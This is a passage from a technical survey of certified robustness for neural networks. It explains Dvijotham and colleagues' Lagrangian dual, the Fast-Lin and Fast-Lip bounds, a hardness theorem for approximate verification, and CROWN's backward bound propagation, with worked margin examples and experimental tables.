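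The networks themselves were not the cause, since Raghunathan and colleagues certified an error of at most 20% on both with a new semidefinite relaxation, which treats the neurons jointly and works for any number of layers. The relaxation took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with about five minutes for the exact linear programs. Raghunathan and colleagues also cite an exact result by Tjeng and Tedrake, whose mixed-integer verifier certified an error of 4.4% for a convolutional MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's procedure.

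## Dvijotham and colleagues' Lagrangian dual, March 2018

Wong and Kolter replaced each ReLU with a triangle and then took the dual of the resulting linear program. In March 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind instead applied Lagrange multipliers directly to the network's equations, which are not convex. Their bound works for any activation function, and finding the multipliers that give the tightest bound is an unconstrained convex problem. But this search takes many passes through the network, while Wong and Kolter's dual network needs only one.

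### Pricing the original equations

Dvijotham and colleagues give the layer equations a vector of prices μ, and the neuron equations h⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(z⁽ⁱ⁾) a vector of prices λ. Here σ can be any activation function. Such prices are usually called Lagrange multipliers. Adding the priced equations to the margin gives the Lagrangian

c·z⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σ μ⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾·(z⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ − W⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾) + Σ λ⁽ⁱ⁾·(h⁽ⁱ⁾ − σ(z⁽ⁱ⁾)).

(Dvijotham and colleagues maximise the violation of a property, so their version is an upper bound. The signs here fit a lower bound on the margin, as in De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*.)

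For a real run of the network, the added terms are zero and the Lagrangian equals the margin. Dvijotham and colleagues drop the equations and let each variable move independently within its own range. The input stays in its box, each z between its pre-activation bounds l and u, and each h between σ(l) and σ(u). The real runs are still among the allowed points, so the minimum of the Lagrangian over these ranges, called the dual function D(μ, λ), cannot exceed the smallest margin.

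Every hidden variable has a finite range, which removes the constraints on the dual variables. In Wong and Kolter's derivation, the dual variables had to cancel the coefficients of the free variables. Here the minimum over each hidden variable is finite whatever its coefficient is. Only the scores z⁽ᵏ⁾ have no range, and setting μ⁽ᵏ⁾ = −c cancels their coefficients, just as ν⁽ᵏ⁾ = −c does in the dual network.

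### One small problem per neuron

No term of the Lagrangian contains more than one unknown, so each unknown can be minimised separately. With μ̂⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀμ⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾, the dual function is the sum of four parts:

- the constants, −Σ μ⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾·b⁽ⁱ⁾
- for the input, the minimum of −μ̂⁽¹⁾·x over the allowed inputs
- for each hidden neuron's output, the minimum of (λ − μ̂)h over its range
- for each hidden neuron's pre-activation, the minimum of μz − λσ(z) between l and u.

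For a box, the input part is −μ̂⁽¹⁾·x⁰ − ε‖μ̂⁽¹⁾‖₁, by the dual-norm formula. Other input sets also work if minimising a linear function over them is easy. For example, if an attacker may change at most ten pixels, each by up to ε, the sum of the ten largest absolute values in μ̂⁽¹⁾ replaces the ℓ1 norm. The output part is linear in h, so its minimum lies at one end of the range.

The activation function matters only in the pre-activation part. For an unstable ReLU, μz − λ·max(0, z) consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. Its minimum is therefore at l, at 0 or at u:

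min(μl, 0, (μ − λ)u).

For a stable ReLU there is only one straight piece, and the minimum is at l or u.

The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Its slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is never more than 1/4. If the minimum lies strictly between l and u, the slope of μz − λσ(z) must be zero there, so

μ = λσ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

This has solutions only if μ/λ is greater than 0 and at most 1/4. They are

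σ(z) = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2, with z = log(σ(z)/(1 − σ(z))).

The minimum is the smallest value of μz − λσ(z) at l, at u and at whichever of these solutions fall between them. For example, if λ = 1, μ = 3/16 and the range is [−2, 2], the solutions are z = −1.10, where σ(z) = 1/4, and z = 1.10, where σ(z) = 3/4. The values at −2, −1.10, 1.10 and 2 are −0.49, −0.46, −0.54 and −0.51, so the minimum is −0.54.

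The final formula in Dvijotham and colleagues' appendix leaves out the conversion from σ(z) back to z, evidently by mistake. Code that copied the formula would check the wrong points and could return a minimum that is too high, making the verifier unsound.

The appendix also covers tanh, which has a similar solution, and max-pooling. Max-pooling outputs the largest of several values, so it needs one case for each value that could be the largest. If an activation function has no such formula, one can cut the range [l, u] into short pieces and bound μz and −λσ(z) separately on each. The resulting bound is valid for any number of pieces and gets tighter as they shrink.

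### Why the search can stop at any time

By Theorem 1 in the paper, D(μ, λ) is a valid bound for every choice of multipliers, and finding the best choice is a convex optimisation problem. The bound is valid by weak duality. For fixed x, z and h, the Lagrangian is linear in μ and λ. D is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave even when the network is non-convex, and any local maximum of D is also a global one.

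Dvijotham and colleagues maximise D with a subgradient method, which is gradient ascent adapted to functions with kinks. (For a concave function, some papers call it a supergradient method, including *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020), which applies it to a related dual.) Each iteration has three steps:

1. Find the x, z and h that minimise the Lagrangian for the current multipliers.
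2. Measure by how much these values violate each equation.
3. Change each multiplier in proportion to the violation of its equation.

For example, if the minimising z is larger than the value the layer below would produce, its multiplier goes up, which penalises a large z more heavily. Each iteration needs only products with the weight matrices and their transposes, much like a forward and a backward pass.

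The method is "anytime", meaning it gives a valid bound whenever it stops. If the bound on a margin becomes positive after ten iterations, the proof is complete and the optimization can stop. A search over the variables of the linear program lacks this property, because the value at any feasible point is at or above the LP optimum and so is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the margin.

Dvijotham and colleagues suggest starting with interval arithmetic for the pre-activation bounds l and u, then tightening them by running the dual on individual neurons. They can also stop these runs early and put the improved bounds back into the Lagrangian for the margin. They consider this a significant advantage over methods that tighten the bounds by solving linear programs.

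### Margin B by hand

Margin B of the running example is h1 − h2 + 1.8. Let μ1 and μ2 be the multipliers on the two pre-activation equations, z1 = x1 + x2 + 1 and z2 = x1 − x2. The multipliers on the ReLU equations can stay fixed at λ1 = −1 and λ2 = 1, which makes the coefficients of h1 and h2 zero. Fixing them does not weaken the bound, because De Palma and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks, λ = μ̂ is at least as good as any other λ. Lagrangian decomposition builds this choice into the dual.

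The dual function is now

D(μ1, μ2) = min(−μ1, 0, 3μ1 + 3) + min(−2μ2, 0, 2μ2 − 2) − |μ1 + μ2| − |μ1 − μ2| + 1.8 − μ1.

The two minima come from the neurons and the two absolute values from the input box. Three choices of multipliers give three familiar bounds:

| μ1, μ2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Input box | Constants | D | Same as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1.8 | −0.2 | IBP |
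| −0.75, 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | 2.55 | 0.05 | Wong and Kolter |
| −0.5, 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2.3 | 0.3 | LP optimum |

When both multipliers are zero, no constraint links the neurons to the input, so each neuron takes its own worst value, as in interval arithmetic. The multipliers in the second row are the values of ν that the dual network computed for h1 and h2.

The subgradient method can get from the first row to the third in two steps. At (0, 0), the Lagrangian is minimized by z2 = 2, any z1 from −1 to 0, and any input in the box. If we choose z1 = 0 and x = (0, 0), the equation for z1 is off by −1 and the equation for z2 by 2. A step of size 0.25 leads to (−0.25, 0.5), where D is 0.05 and the margin is already certified. The minimum there is at z1 = 0 and x = (1, −1), with a tie between z2 = 2 and z2 = −2. If we choose z2 = 2, the equations are off by −1 and 0, and another step of size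 0.25 leads to (−0.5, 0.5), where D is 0.3.

Breaking the tie the other way, with z2 = −2, gives violations of −1 and −4, and the same step size leads to (−0.5, −0.5), where D is −1.7. This bound is still valid but far worse than the one before the step. Subgradient methods can worsen the bound like this at a kink, so an implementation should keep the best bound it has found and shrink its steps over time.

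### How tight the bound can get

For ReLU networks, starting from the exact equations cannot give a tighter bound than starting from the triangle relaxation. Theorem 2 states that the dual problem for these networks is equivalent to the dual of Ehlers's linear program, so its best value is the LP optimum when both use the same pre-activation bounds.

The reason lies in the expression min(μl, 0, (μ − λ)u), whose three entries are the values of μz − λh at the corners of the triangle. They match the corner values in Wong and Kolter's appendix, with μ and λ in place of ν and ν̂. A linear expression reaches its minimum over a triangle at a corner, and all three corners lie on the ReLU's graph, so minimising over the graph gives the same answer as minimising over the triangle. Dvijotham and colleagues never draw the triangle, but putting a Lagrange multiplier on the ReLU equation has the same effect.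 Salman and colleagues later showed that a similar argument links other activation functions to the smallest convex region around their graphs.

For smooth activation functions, Dvijotham and colleagues also looked for cases where they could guarantee the quality of an answer in advance. This is difficult because exact verification is NP-hard even for a sigmoid network with one hidden layer. For networks with one hidden layer whose inputs lie in an ℓ2 ball, they showed that a simple iteration converges to the exact worst input if the radius is small enough. Each step computes the gradient of the margin at the current point, then goes from the centre of the ball to its edge in the direction that lowers the margin. For larger radii, they replace the network with a quadratic approximation and solve that exactly, with an error of at most a constant times the cube of the radius. They acknowledge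 that the assumptions are too strong for most practical situations.

### Experiments on smooth and adversarially trained networks

Dvijotham and colleagues experimented mainly on networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid, because for ReLU their method reduces to a known relaxation. Each method had 300 seconds per verification problem, each consisting of one test image and one rival class. They compared their certified error with the semidefinite bound of Raghunathan and colleagues and with the error under an attack.

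For perturbations of up to 2 pixel units, their certified error nearly matched the error under attack. Two units is an ε of about 0.008, while an ε of 0.1 is about 26 units. The semidefinite bound was useful only on the smallest network, which had 20 hidden neurons. The comparison put that bound at a disadvantage, though, because it is limited to one hidden layer and had worked well mainly on networks trained against it.

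They then tested networks with several layers that had been trained without a certificate, using adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked versions of its training images. On MNIST, the bounds were fairly tight at small radii. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, Dvijotham and colleagues said their verified bounds were, to their knowledge, the first non-trivial ones, but conceded that the quality of the model was "rather poor".

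They also acknowledged that Wong and Kolter, and Raghunathan and colleagues, had stronger results at larger radii, such as ε = 0.1, on networks trained for those groups' bounds. They left training with the dual to future work. In favor of the new method, they argued that it can verify a network regardless of how it was trained. The results support this claim, but the bounds were tight at radii less than a tenth of the one in Wong and Kolter's MNIST experiment.

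Dvijotham and colleagues showed on two further tasks that the framework could handle other properties. In one, they bounded how often small input changes could make a classifier switch its prediction about a GitHub repository's future activity. In the other, they bounded how far the sum of two predicted MNIST digits could move from the true sum when an attacker divided a perturbation budget between the digits.

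### The dispute over convexity

Dvijotham and colleagues object that Wong and Kolter turn a constrained convex dual into an unconstrained non-convex problem. Wong and Kolter themselves call the dual network a "non-convex network representation of the dual problem" in their conclusion.

The non-convexity comes from depth. In the dual network, the value ν at an unstable neuron with negative ν̂ is αν̂, and ν̂ contains the α values of the layers above. With two hidden layers, the bound can contain products such as α1α2. Such a product is not concave, because it is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1) but only 1/4 halfway between them, below their average of 1/2. Gradient ascent on such a function may stop at a point that is not the global maximum. With one hidden layer there are no such products, and the bound is concave in α. In Dvijotham and colleagues' dual, the multipliers of different layers are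 separate variables and are never multiplied together.

However, the objection applies to optimizing α, which Wong and Kolter do not do. Their fixed α gives a sound bound whether or not the problem of choosing α is convex, and it keeps the backward pass fast enough for training. The bound is looser on networks not trained for it, as on margin A. The convex dual can close that gap for a given network, but it needs many iterations for each image and rival class.

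Dvijotham and colleagues' experiments do not settle which approach is better for ReLU networks, because they include no direct comparison with the dual network. Later evidence suggests that convexity was less of an advantage than they had expected. It comes from Bunel, Hinder and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*, with Dvijotham as a co-author. They returned to the relaxed problem itself and wrote each neuron's output as

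h = (1 − θ)·(lowest value allowed) + θ·(highest value allowed), with θ between 0 and 1.

The unknowns are then the input and one θ per neuron, each with a simple range. Gradient descent with backpropagation can search over them, and the gradients also provide the multipliers for a valid bound. With every θ fixed at 0, the relaxed ReLU network becomes the original network and the search becomes an ordinary adversarial attack. The new problem is not convex, but it has the same optimum as the relaxation, and Bunel, Hinder and colleagues proved that a modified form of gradient descent always reaches it.

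They compared this method with the 2018 dual on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The method was 3 to 50 times faster, depending on the network, and its bounds were always tighter. On a ReLU network with 46,912 hidden neurons, it took 175 milliseconds on average, compared with about 1.1 seconds for the dual. Both problems have the same optimal value, so the difference comes from how quickly each method approaches it. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the dual is slow because its objective is extremely non-smooth, a difficulty that the tie in margin B shows on a small scale. They add that the dual's multipliers are unbounded, so good starting values are hard to guess.

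The non-convex problem that did well differs from Wong and Kolter's, so its success is not evidence for their version. But their dual network can provide starting values for the multipliers. De Palma and colleagues proved that for any ReLU network, Wong and Kolter's bound equals the value of the 2018 dual at one particular choice of multipliers, as in the second row of the table for margin B. A single backward pass computes these multipliers, and the subgradient method can then improve the bound.

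## Fast-Lin reaches the same bound without duality, April 2018

Wong and Kolter obtained their bounds by assigning dual variables to a network's constraints, as did Dvijotham and colleagues. A month after Dvijotham and colleagues, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described Fast-Lin, which uses no dual variables. It encloses every unstable ReLU between two straight lines, then substitutes these lines into the network's equations until only the inputs remain. The resulting bound equals the one the dual network computes.

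### Two parallel lines

For an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u, Fast-Lin uses

d·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ d·(z − l), with d = u/(u − l).

The upper line is the sloping side of the triangle relaxation. The lower line has the same slope, d, but passes through the origin. It is valid because d lies between 0 and 1, so the line is below 0 for negative z and below z for positive z.

In the running example, the lines for h1 are 0.75z1 and 0.75z1 + 0.75, and the lines for h2 are 0.5z2 and 0.5z2 + 1. Between l and u, each pair of lines encloses a parallelogram that contains the triangle and has twice its area. The extra area includes values that a ReLU can never output, such as h1 = −0.75 at z1 = −1.

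Salman and colleagues point out that two other verifiers from 2018, DeepZ and Neurify, also use a pair of parallel lines.

### Substituting backwards

Suppose a margin contains the term w·h, where h is the output of an unstable neuron. To get a lower bound on the margin, replace h with its lower line if w is positive and with its upper line if w is negative. An upper bound uses the opposite lines. In margin B, h1 has a positive weight and h2 a negative one, so

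h1 − h2 + 1.8 ≥ 0.75(x1 + x2 + 1) − 0.5(x1 − x2) − 1 + 1.8 = 0.25x1 + 1.25x2 + 1.55.

By the dual-norm formula, the minimum of the right-hand side over the box is 1.55 − 1.5 = 0.05.

In a deeper network, the first substitution gives a linear function of the last hidden layer's pre-activations. These are linear in the previous layer's outputs, so the expression is again a linear function of a hidden layer's outputs, but one layer earlier. Fast-Lin repeats the substitution until it reaches the inputs. Each substitution can only lower the expression, so the final linear function is at or below the margin everywhere in the ball.

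Weng and colleagues write this with four kinds of matrices. With the layers numbered as before, so that z⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the outputs, they are:

- D⁽ⁱ⁾, the dual network's diagonal matrix for hidden layer i, with entries 0, 1 and u/(u − l).
- A⁽ⁱ⁾, the coefficients of the outputs on the pre-activations z⁽ⁱ⁾, with one row per output. The recursion starts with A⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾D⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ and continues with A⁽ⁱ⁾ = A⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾W⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾. D⁽¹⁾ is the identity, so A⁽¹⁾ holds the coefficients on the inputs.
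- H⁽ⁱ⁾, which marks where the lower bound uses an upper line. Its entry for neuron r and output j is the neuron's l if the neuron is unstable and its coefficient in row j of A⁽ⁱ⁾ is negative, and 0 otherwise.
- T⁽ⁱ⁾, which does the same for the upper bound, so it contains l where the coefficient is positive.

For one output, with A standing for its row and H for its column, the lower bound is

A⁽¹⁾x⁰ + b⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + Σ A⁽ⁱ⁾(b⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ − H⁽ⁱ⁾) − ε‖A⁽¹⁾‖_q,

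where the sum runs over the hidden layers. The upper bound has T in place of H and adds the last term instead of subtracting it. The norm is again the dual norm: for an ℓp ball, q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an ℓ1 ball, it is the largest absolute coefficient.

Because the two bounding lines have the same slope d, the coefficient on z is w·d whichever line the sign of w selects, so the same matrices A give both the lower and the upper bound. Weng and colleagues call this the key to the method's speed. Later in 2018, CROWN introduced unequal slopes, which require separate matrices for the two bounds.

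The parallelogram can also make Fast-Lin's bounds looser than those of IBP. If the output in the running example were h1, IBP would give a lower bound of 0 and Fast-Lin would give −0.75. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021), which presents a later training method, describes Fast-Lin's bounds as tighter than those of IBP, which is true for both margins in the example but not for h1.

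### Hidden layers and the certified radius

The formula requires l and u for every hidden neuron. Like Wong and Kolter's method, Fast-Lin computes them layer by layer, treating each hidden layer in turn as the output and reusing the matrix products from earlier layers.

Weng and colleagues compare the computation per layer to the matrix products of forward propagation, which somewhat understates it. For a single image, forward propagation multiplies each weight matrix by a vector, while Fast-Lin multiplies it by a matrix with a row for every neuron it is bounding. With n neurons per layer, Fast-Lin does about n times as much arithmetic. Wong and Kolter considered this same computation the worst-scaling part of their own method.

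For the last layer, Fast-Lin subtracts the rival class's row of weights from the true class's row and bounds the margin directly. Bounding the two scores separately would ignore how they vary together. For example, if the true class's score in margin B were h1 and the rival's were h2 − 1.8, the true class's score would have a lower bound of −0.75 and the rival's an upper bound of 0.2. Subtracting these gives a lower bound of −0.95 on the margin, whereas the direct bound is 0.05.

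Fast-Lin finds the certified radius by binary search on ε. For each value, it recomputes all the bounds, then tries a larger ε if the margin's lower bound is positive and a smaller one otherwise. Wong and Kolter used Newton's method, which takes fewer steps but requires a derivative.

In the running example, Fast-Lin certifies margin B but not margin A at ε = 1, so the search tries smaller radii. Certification succeeds at 0.5 and 0.75 but fails at 0.875, and the search converges to about 0.81. An exact LP solver would certify a radius of 1.15, and the nearest input that changes the prediction is 1.4 away.

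### Why the two methods agree

Each quantity in Fast-Lin has a counterpart in the dual network, usually with the sign reversed:

| | Dual network | Fast-Lin | Value for margin B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients on z1, z2, z3 | −ν⁽²⁾ | A⁽²⁾ | 0.75, −0.5, 0 |
| Coefficients on x1, x2 | −ν̂⁽¹⁾ | A⁽¹⁾ | 0.25, 1.25 |
| Bias terms | −Σ ν⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾·b⁽ⁱ⁾ | b⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + Σ A⁽ⁱ⁾b⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ | 2.55 |
| Input box | −ε‖ν̂⁽¹⁾‖₁ | −ε‖A⁽¹⁾‖₁ | −1.5 |
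| Unstable neurons | Σ l·max(0, ν) | −Σ A⁽ⁱ⁾H⁽ⁱ⁾ | −1 |
| Bound | J | Lower bound | 0.05 |

Weng and colleagues write that the two frameworks "coincidentally produce the same procedure" for computing the bounds of each layer, namely Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1.

The two bounds agree because substituting a line for h amounts to choosing multipliers for the constraints in the dual. If h has a positive coefficient a, replacing it with the lower line dz uses the inequality h ≥ dz, which is the weighted sum of two sides of the triangle, h ≥ z with weight d and h ≥ 0 with weight 1 − d. The substitution therefore gives h ≥ z a multiplier of da and h ≥ 0 a multiplier of (1 − d)a. If a is negative, replacing h with the upper line gives the sloping side a multiplier of |a|/(u − l). All of these multipliers are nonnegative. The substitution also removes h from the expression, so its coefficient is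 zero, as the dual constraints require.

So the lines define a feasible point of the dual, and the dual objective at that point equals Fast-Lin's bound. The same argument works for a lower line through the origin with any slope from 0 to 1, and that slope is then Wong and Kolter's α. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) wrote out this translation between slopes and dual variables.

Weng and colleagues say they chose the slope u/(u − l) for computational efficiency, and contrast this with the justification in Wong and Kolter's appendix. But Wong and Kolter also chose it because it makes the backward pass linear, the same property that lets Fast-Lin use one set of matrices for both bounds.

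*Fastened CROWN* (2019) calls the two works concurrent, but Weng and colleagues evidently knew of Wong and Kolter's earlier result by the time they published. They derive their bound in their own way, but they cite Wong and Kolter's paper, use its linear program as a baseline, and thank both men for discussions.

*Fastened CROWN* also proves that if a relaxation allows only one lower and one upper line per neuron, backward substitution finds the exact optimum of the resulting linear program. The proof is for CROWN, which includes Fast-Lin's parallel lines as a special case. So for given l and u, Fast-Lin's bound is looser than the triangle relaxation's LP optimum only because Fast-Lin replaces the triangle's two lower sides with a single line.

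### How close and how fast

Weng and colleagues tested Fast-Lin on fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR images. For each network they took 100 random test images, skipping any that the network misclassified, and averaged the certified radius against a randomly chosen wrong class. All timings are per image on a single CPU core.

Weng et al. compared Fast-Lin with two methods that use the triangle relaxation. "LP-Full" solves linear programs for the neurons in every layer as well as for the margin. "LP" solves only the program for the margin and takes the neurons' bounds l and u from Fast-Lin. On the smallest networks, Reluplex could also compute the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. In the table, 3×[1024] means a three-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, and all distances are in the ℓ∞ norm.

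| Network | Fast-Lin | LP | LP-Full | Reluplex (exact) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[20] | 0.0309 (3.25 ms) | 0.0319 (234 ms) | 0.0319 (1.93 s) | 0.07765 (38 s) | 0.0806 |
| MNIST 3×[20] | 0.0229 (6.12 ms) | 0.0241 (291 ms) | 0.0246 (7.16 s) | 0.06824 (11.6 h) | 0.0811 |
| MNIST 2×[1024] | 0.03083 (156 ms) | 0.03386 (20.8 s) | – | – | 0.1291 |
| MNIST 3×[1024] | 0.02216 (1.12 s) | 0.02428 (52.7 s) | – | – | 0.1484 |
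| MNIST 4×[1024] | 0.00823 (2.25 s) | – | – | – | 0.1303 |
| CIFAR 5×[2048] | 0.00170 (26.2 s) | – | – | – | 0.0235 |
| CIFAR 6×[2048] | 0.00090 (37.0 s) | – | – | – | 0.0187 |

On the 2×[20] network, Fast-Lin's radius was only 3% below LP-Full's, but the exact distance was 2.5 times as large. Nearly all of the gap to the exact distance therefore came from the triangle relaxation, and better lower slopes could have closed very little of it. The choice of slope mattered more for ℓ2 perturbations, where Fast-Lin's radius on this network was 32% below LP-Full's.

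Wong and Kolter had found a wider gap between J and the LP optimum on a normally trained network. The two findings are compatible because Wong and Kolter compared bounds on the margin, while Weng and colleagues compared radii. If the bound falls steeply as the ball grows, a large difference in the margin bounds may correspond to only a small difference in radius.

For the larger networks, there is no exact value to compare with, only the distance at which an attack succeeded. That distance was about 4 times Fast-Lin's radius on the two-layer MNIST network, 16 times on the four-layer one and 21 times on the six-layer CIFAR network. Most of the gap on the deep networks is probably due to looseness in the bound, because on the small networks the attack came within 4% and 19% of the exact distance. A better attack might still narrow the gaps.

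The abstract claims that the new algorithms are 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods based on linear programming. The two ends of this range come from very different comparisons, both for ℓ1 perturbations:

- The factor of 33 compares LP with Fast-Lip, a slower companion to Fast-Lin, on the 2×[1024] network. Fast-Lip took 1.17 seconds and LP took 38.9.
- The factor of 14,000 compares LP-Full with Fast-Lin on the tiny 3×[20] network, where Fast-Lin took 5.56 milliseconds and LP-Full took 82 seconds.

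On the large networks, with ℓ∞ perturbations and a single target class, Fast-Lin was 42 to 172 times faster than LP. The advantage grows when a verifier must rule out every other class, because Fast-Lin bounds all the outputs using the same matrices, while LP needs a new program for each class. In that case, Fast-Lin took 0.9 seconds on the 3×[1024] network and LP took 227 seconds. These comparisons are conservative in one respect, because Weng and colleagues wrote Fast-Lin in Python and turned off its parallel processing, while the LP baseline used the commercial solver Gurobi.

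They also compared Fast-Lin with an older certificate based on the product of the weight matrices' operator norms. A matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. On the 3×[1024] network, the older certificate gave an ℓ∞ radius of 0.00007, about 300 times smaller than Fast-Lin's. It was more competitive for ℓ2 perturbations. On the four-layer MNIST network, with the least likely class as the target, it certified a radius of 0.237, compared with 0.207 for Fast-Lin.

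Finally, they used the bounds to evaluate two defences on the 3×[1024] architecture. Adversarial training raised the average certified radius from 0.022 to 0.173. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another, raised it to 0.038. Only the adversarial training result shows that the defence worked, because 0.173 is more than the 0.148 at which attacks succeeded on the undefended network. The increase to 0.038 could mean that distillation made the network more robust, or merely easier to certify. Carlini and Wagner had already broken defensive distillation.

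### Fast-Lip

The companion algorithm, Fast-Lip, bounds how quickly a margin can change. It uses l and u from Fast-Lin to identify the unstable neurons, then works through the layers to find the largest absolute value each component of the margin's gradient can have when these neurons are on or off in any combination. The norm of these maxima bounds the gradient, and dividing the margin at the centre of the ball by this norm gives a certified radius, capped at the size of the ball. For margin B, the two components can reach 1 and 2, so Fast-Lip bounds the ℓ1 norm of the gradient by 3. The true norm never exceeds 2, because the two maxima require different on/off patterns. For ℓ1 perturbations, the relevant norm is the largest component, so combining the maxima does not loosen the bound. This probably explains why Fast-Lip did best on ℓ1 perturbations, with a radius of 5.10 on the 2×[1024]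 network against 4.47 for LP and 3.88 for Fast-Lin. It deteriorated faster than Fast-Lin with depth, and on the 5×[2048] network its ℓ∞ radius was less than a fifth of Fast-Lin's.

### A limit on every fast method

Weng and colleagues also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a nearly exact radius for every network. If r₀ is the distance to the nearest adversarial example and r is the radius an algorithm certifies, its approximation ratio is r₀/r. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns ℓ1 perturbations of ReLU networks with n neurons. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which few computer scientists believe.)

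The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. In the simplest version, the network has one input per set, which is 1 if the set is chosen and 0 if not. Each element has an OR gate that outputs 1 if any chosen set contains it. The gate uses the same ReLU formula as Katz and colleagues' proof for Reluplex. A last ReLU computes

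max(0, v₁ + … + vₙ − n + 1),

where the v's are the outputs of the n gates. It is positive only if every element is covered. Starting from the all-zero input, each chosen set adds 1 to the ℓ1 distance, so the distance to the nearest adversarial example is the size of the smallest cover.

Earlier work had shown that approximating this size to within (1 − o(1)) ln n is NP-hard, and the network extends that result to verification. For real-valued inputs, Weng and colleagues add neurons that don't respond to an input until it is almost 1, because otherwise an attacker could reduce the distance by choosing fractions of sets.

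More hardness results of this kind have followed. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers ReLU networks only four neurons wide that run repeatedly on their own output. Approximating their worst-case output to within a fixed error below 1/4 is NP-hard, even if the number of repetitions is no larger than the size of the problem. According to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), the difficulty of exact verification does not depend on finely tuned weights either.

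For a network of 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. The theorem limits how good a guarantee can be, but Weng and colleagues prove no guarantee of closeness for Fast-Lin, so its radius could be more than 9 times too small. The theorem also doesn't explain the gaps in their experiments, because it concerns the hardest networks, such as those that encode set cover, and a trained image classifier may be much easier to verify. A fast method could be tight on every network that anyone trains without contradicting the theorem. Wong and Kolter's robust MNIST network is already an encouraging case, since its certified error was close to its error under attack.

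## CROWN's backward propagation of linear bounds, November 2018

Fast-Lin encloses each unstable neuron between two lines with the same slope. Seven months later, Zhang, Weng and colleagues dropped that restriction in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). Their method, CROWN, works with any line above the activation function and any line below it, so it can fit a ReLU more closely and also enclose smooth curves such as the sigmoid. However, CROWN roughly doubles the computation and requires choosing a slope for every unstable neuron. A poor choice can make the bound looser than Fast-Lin's.

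### The backward pass

For a neuron with activation function σ and pre-activation bounds l and u, CROWN needs two lines that satisfy

sz + t ≤ σ(z) ≤ s′z + t′ for every z between l and u.

A stable ReLU is itself a line on this range, so it serves as both its own upper and its own lower line.

Theorem 3.2 in the paper combines these lines into one linear function of the input that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. As an algorithm, it carries a row of coefficients a and a constant r from the output back to the input. It starts with a = c and r = 0, where c picks out the margin from the scores z⁽ᵏ⁾, and then repeats three steps:

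1. Pass the linear layer z⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾. Add a·b⁽ⁱ⁾ to r, then replace a with aW⁽ⁱ⁾. The margin is now at least a·h⁽ⁱ⁾ + r.
2. If h⁽ⁱ⁾ is the input x, stop.
3. Pass the activation functions. For each neuron j, use the lower line if aⱼ is positive or zero, and the upper line if aⱼ is negative. Add aⱼ times the line's intercept to r, then multiply aⱼ by the line's slope. The margin is now at least a·z⁽ⁱ⁾ + r. Go back to step 1 with the layer below.

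The dual-norm formula then gives the bound over the whole ball:

a·x⁰ − ε‖a‖_q + r.

The sign rule in step 3 holds because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. If h has the coefficient −2, increasing h lowers the margin, so a lower bound on the margin requires an upper bound on h. The rule uses the sign of the neuron's total coefficient, which combines all the weights and slopes between that neuron and the output. The same neuron may therefore require its lower line for one rival class and its upper line for another.

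### Two sets of coefficients

An upper bound on the same quantity uses the opposite lines. In Fast-Lin, both lines have the same slope, so swapping them changes only the constants, and both bounds use the same matrix of coefficients. In CROWN the slopes change too, so the two sets of coefficients start to differ at the first unstable neuron. Further back they may differ in sign, which leads to different choices of line. Zhang and colleagues therefore define two matrices for each layer, Λ for the upper bounds and Ω for the lower bounds.

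The margins themselves need only lower bounds, but the hidden layers need both, and CROWN computes these layer by layer as Fast-Lin does.

For a network with m layers of n neurons each and n outputs, bounding layer k means carrying n rows of coefficients back through k layers. Each step back requires multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations. Layer k therefore takes a number of operations proportional to kn³, and the whole network takes O(m²n³). Fast-Lin's operation count grows at the same rate, but it uses one coefficient matrix per layer instead of CROWN's two.

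To find a certified radius, CROWN uses the same binary search on ε as Fast-Lin.

### The adaptive rule for ReLU

For an unstable ReLU, the only real choice is the slope of the lower line. The tightest upper line is the upper side of the triangle, because any valid upper line must be at or above the graph at both l and u. The best lower lines pass through the origin with a slope s between 0 and 1, because any other valid lower line lies below one of them.

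Zhang and colleagues choose the slope that minimises the area between the line sz and the ReLU. To the left of zero, the ReLU is flat and the line is below it, which contributes sl²/2. To the right, the ReLU has slope 1, which contributes (1 − s)u²/2. The total is

(sl² + (1 − s)u²)/2.

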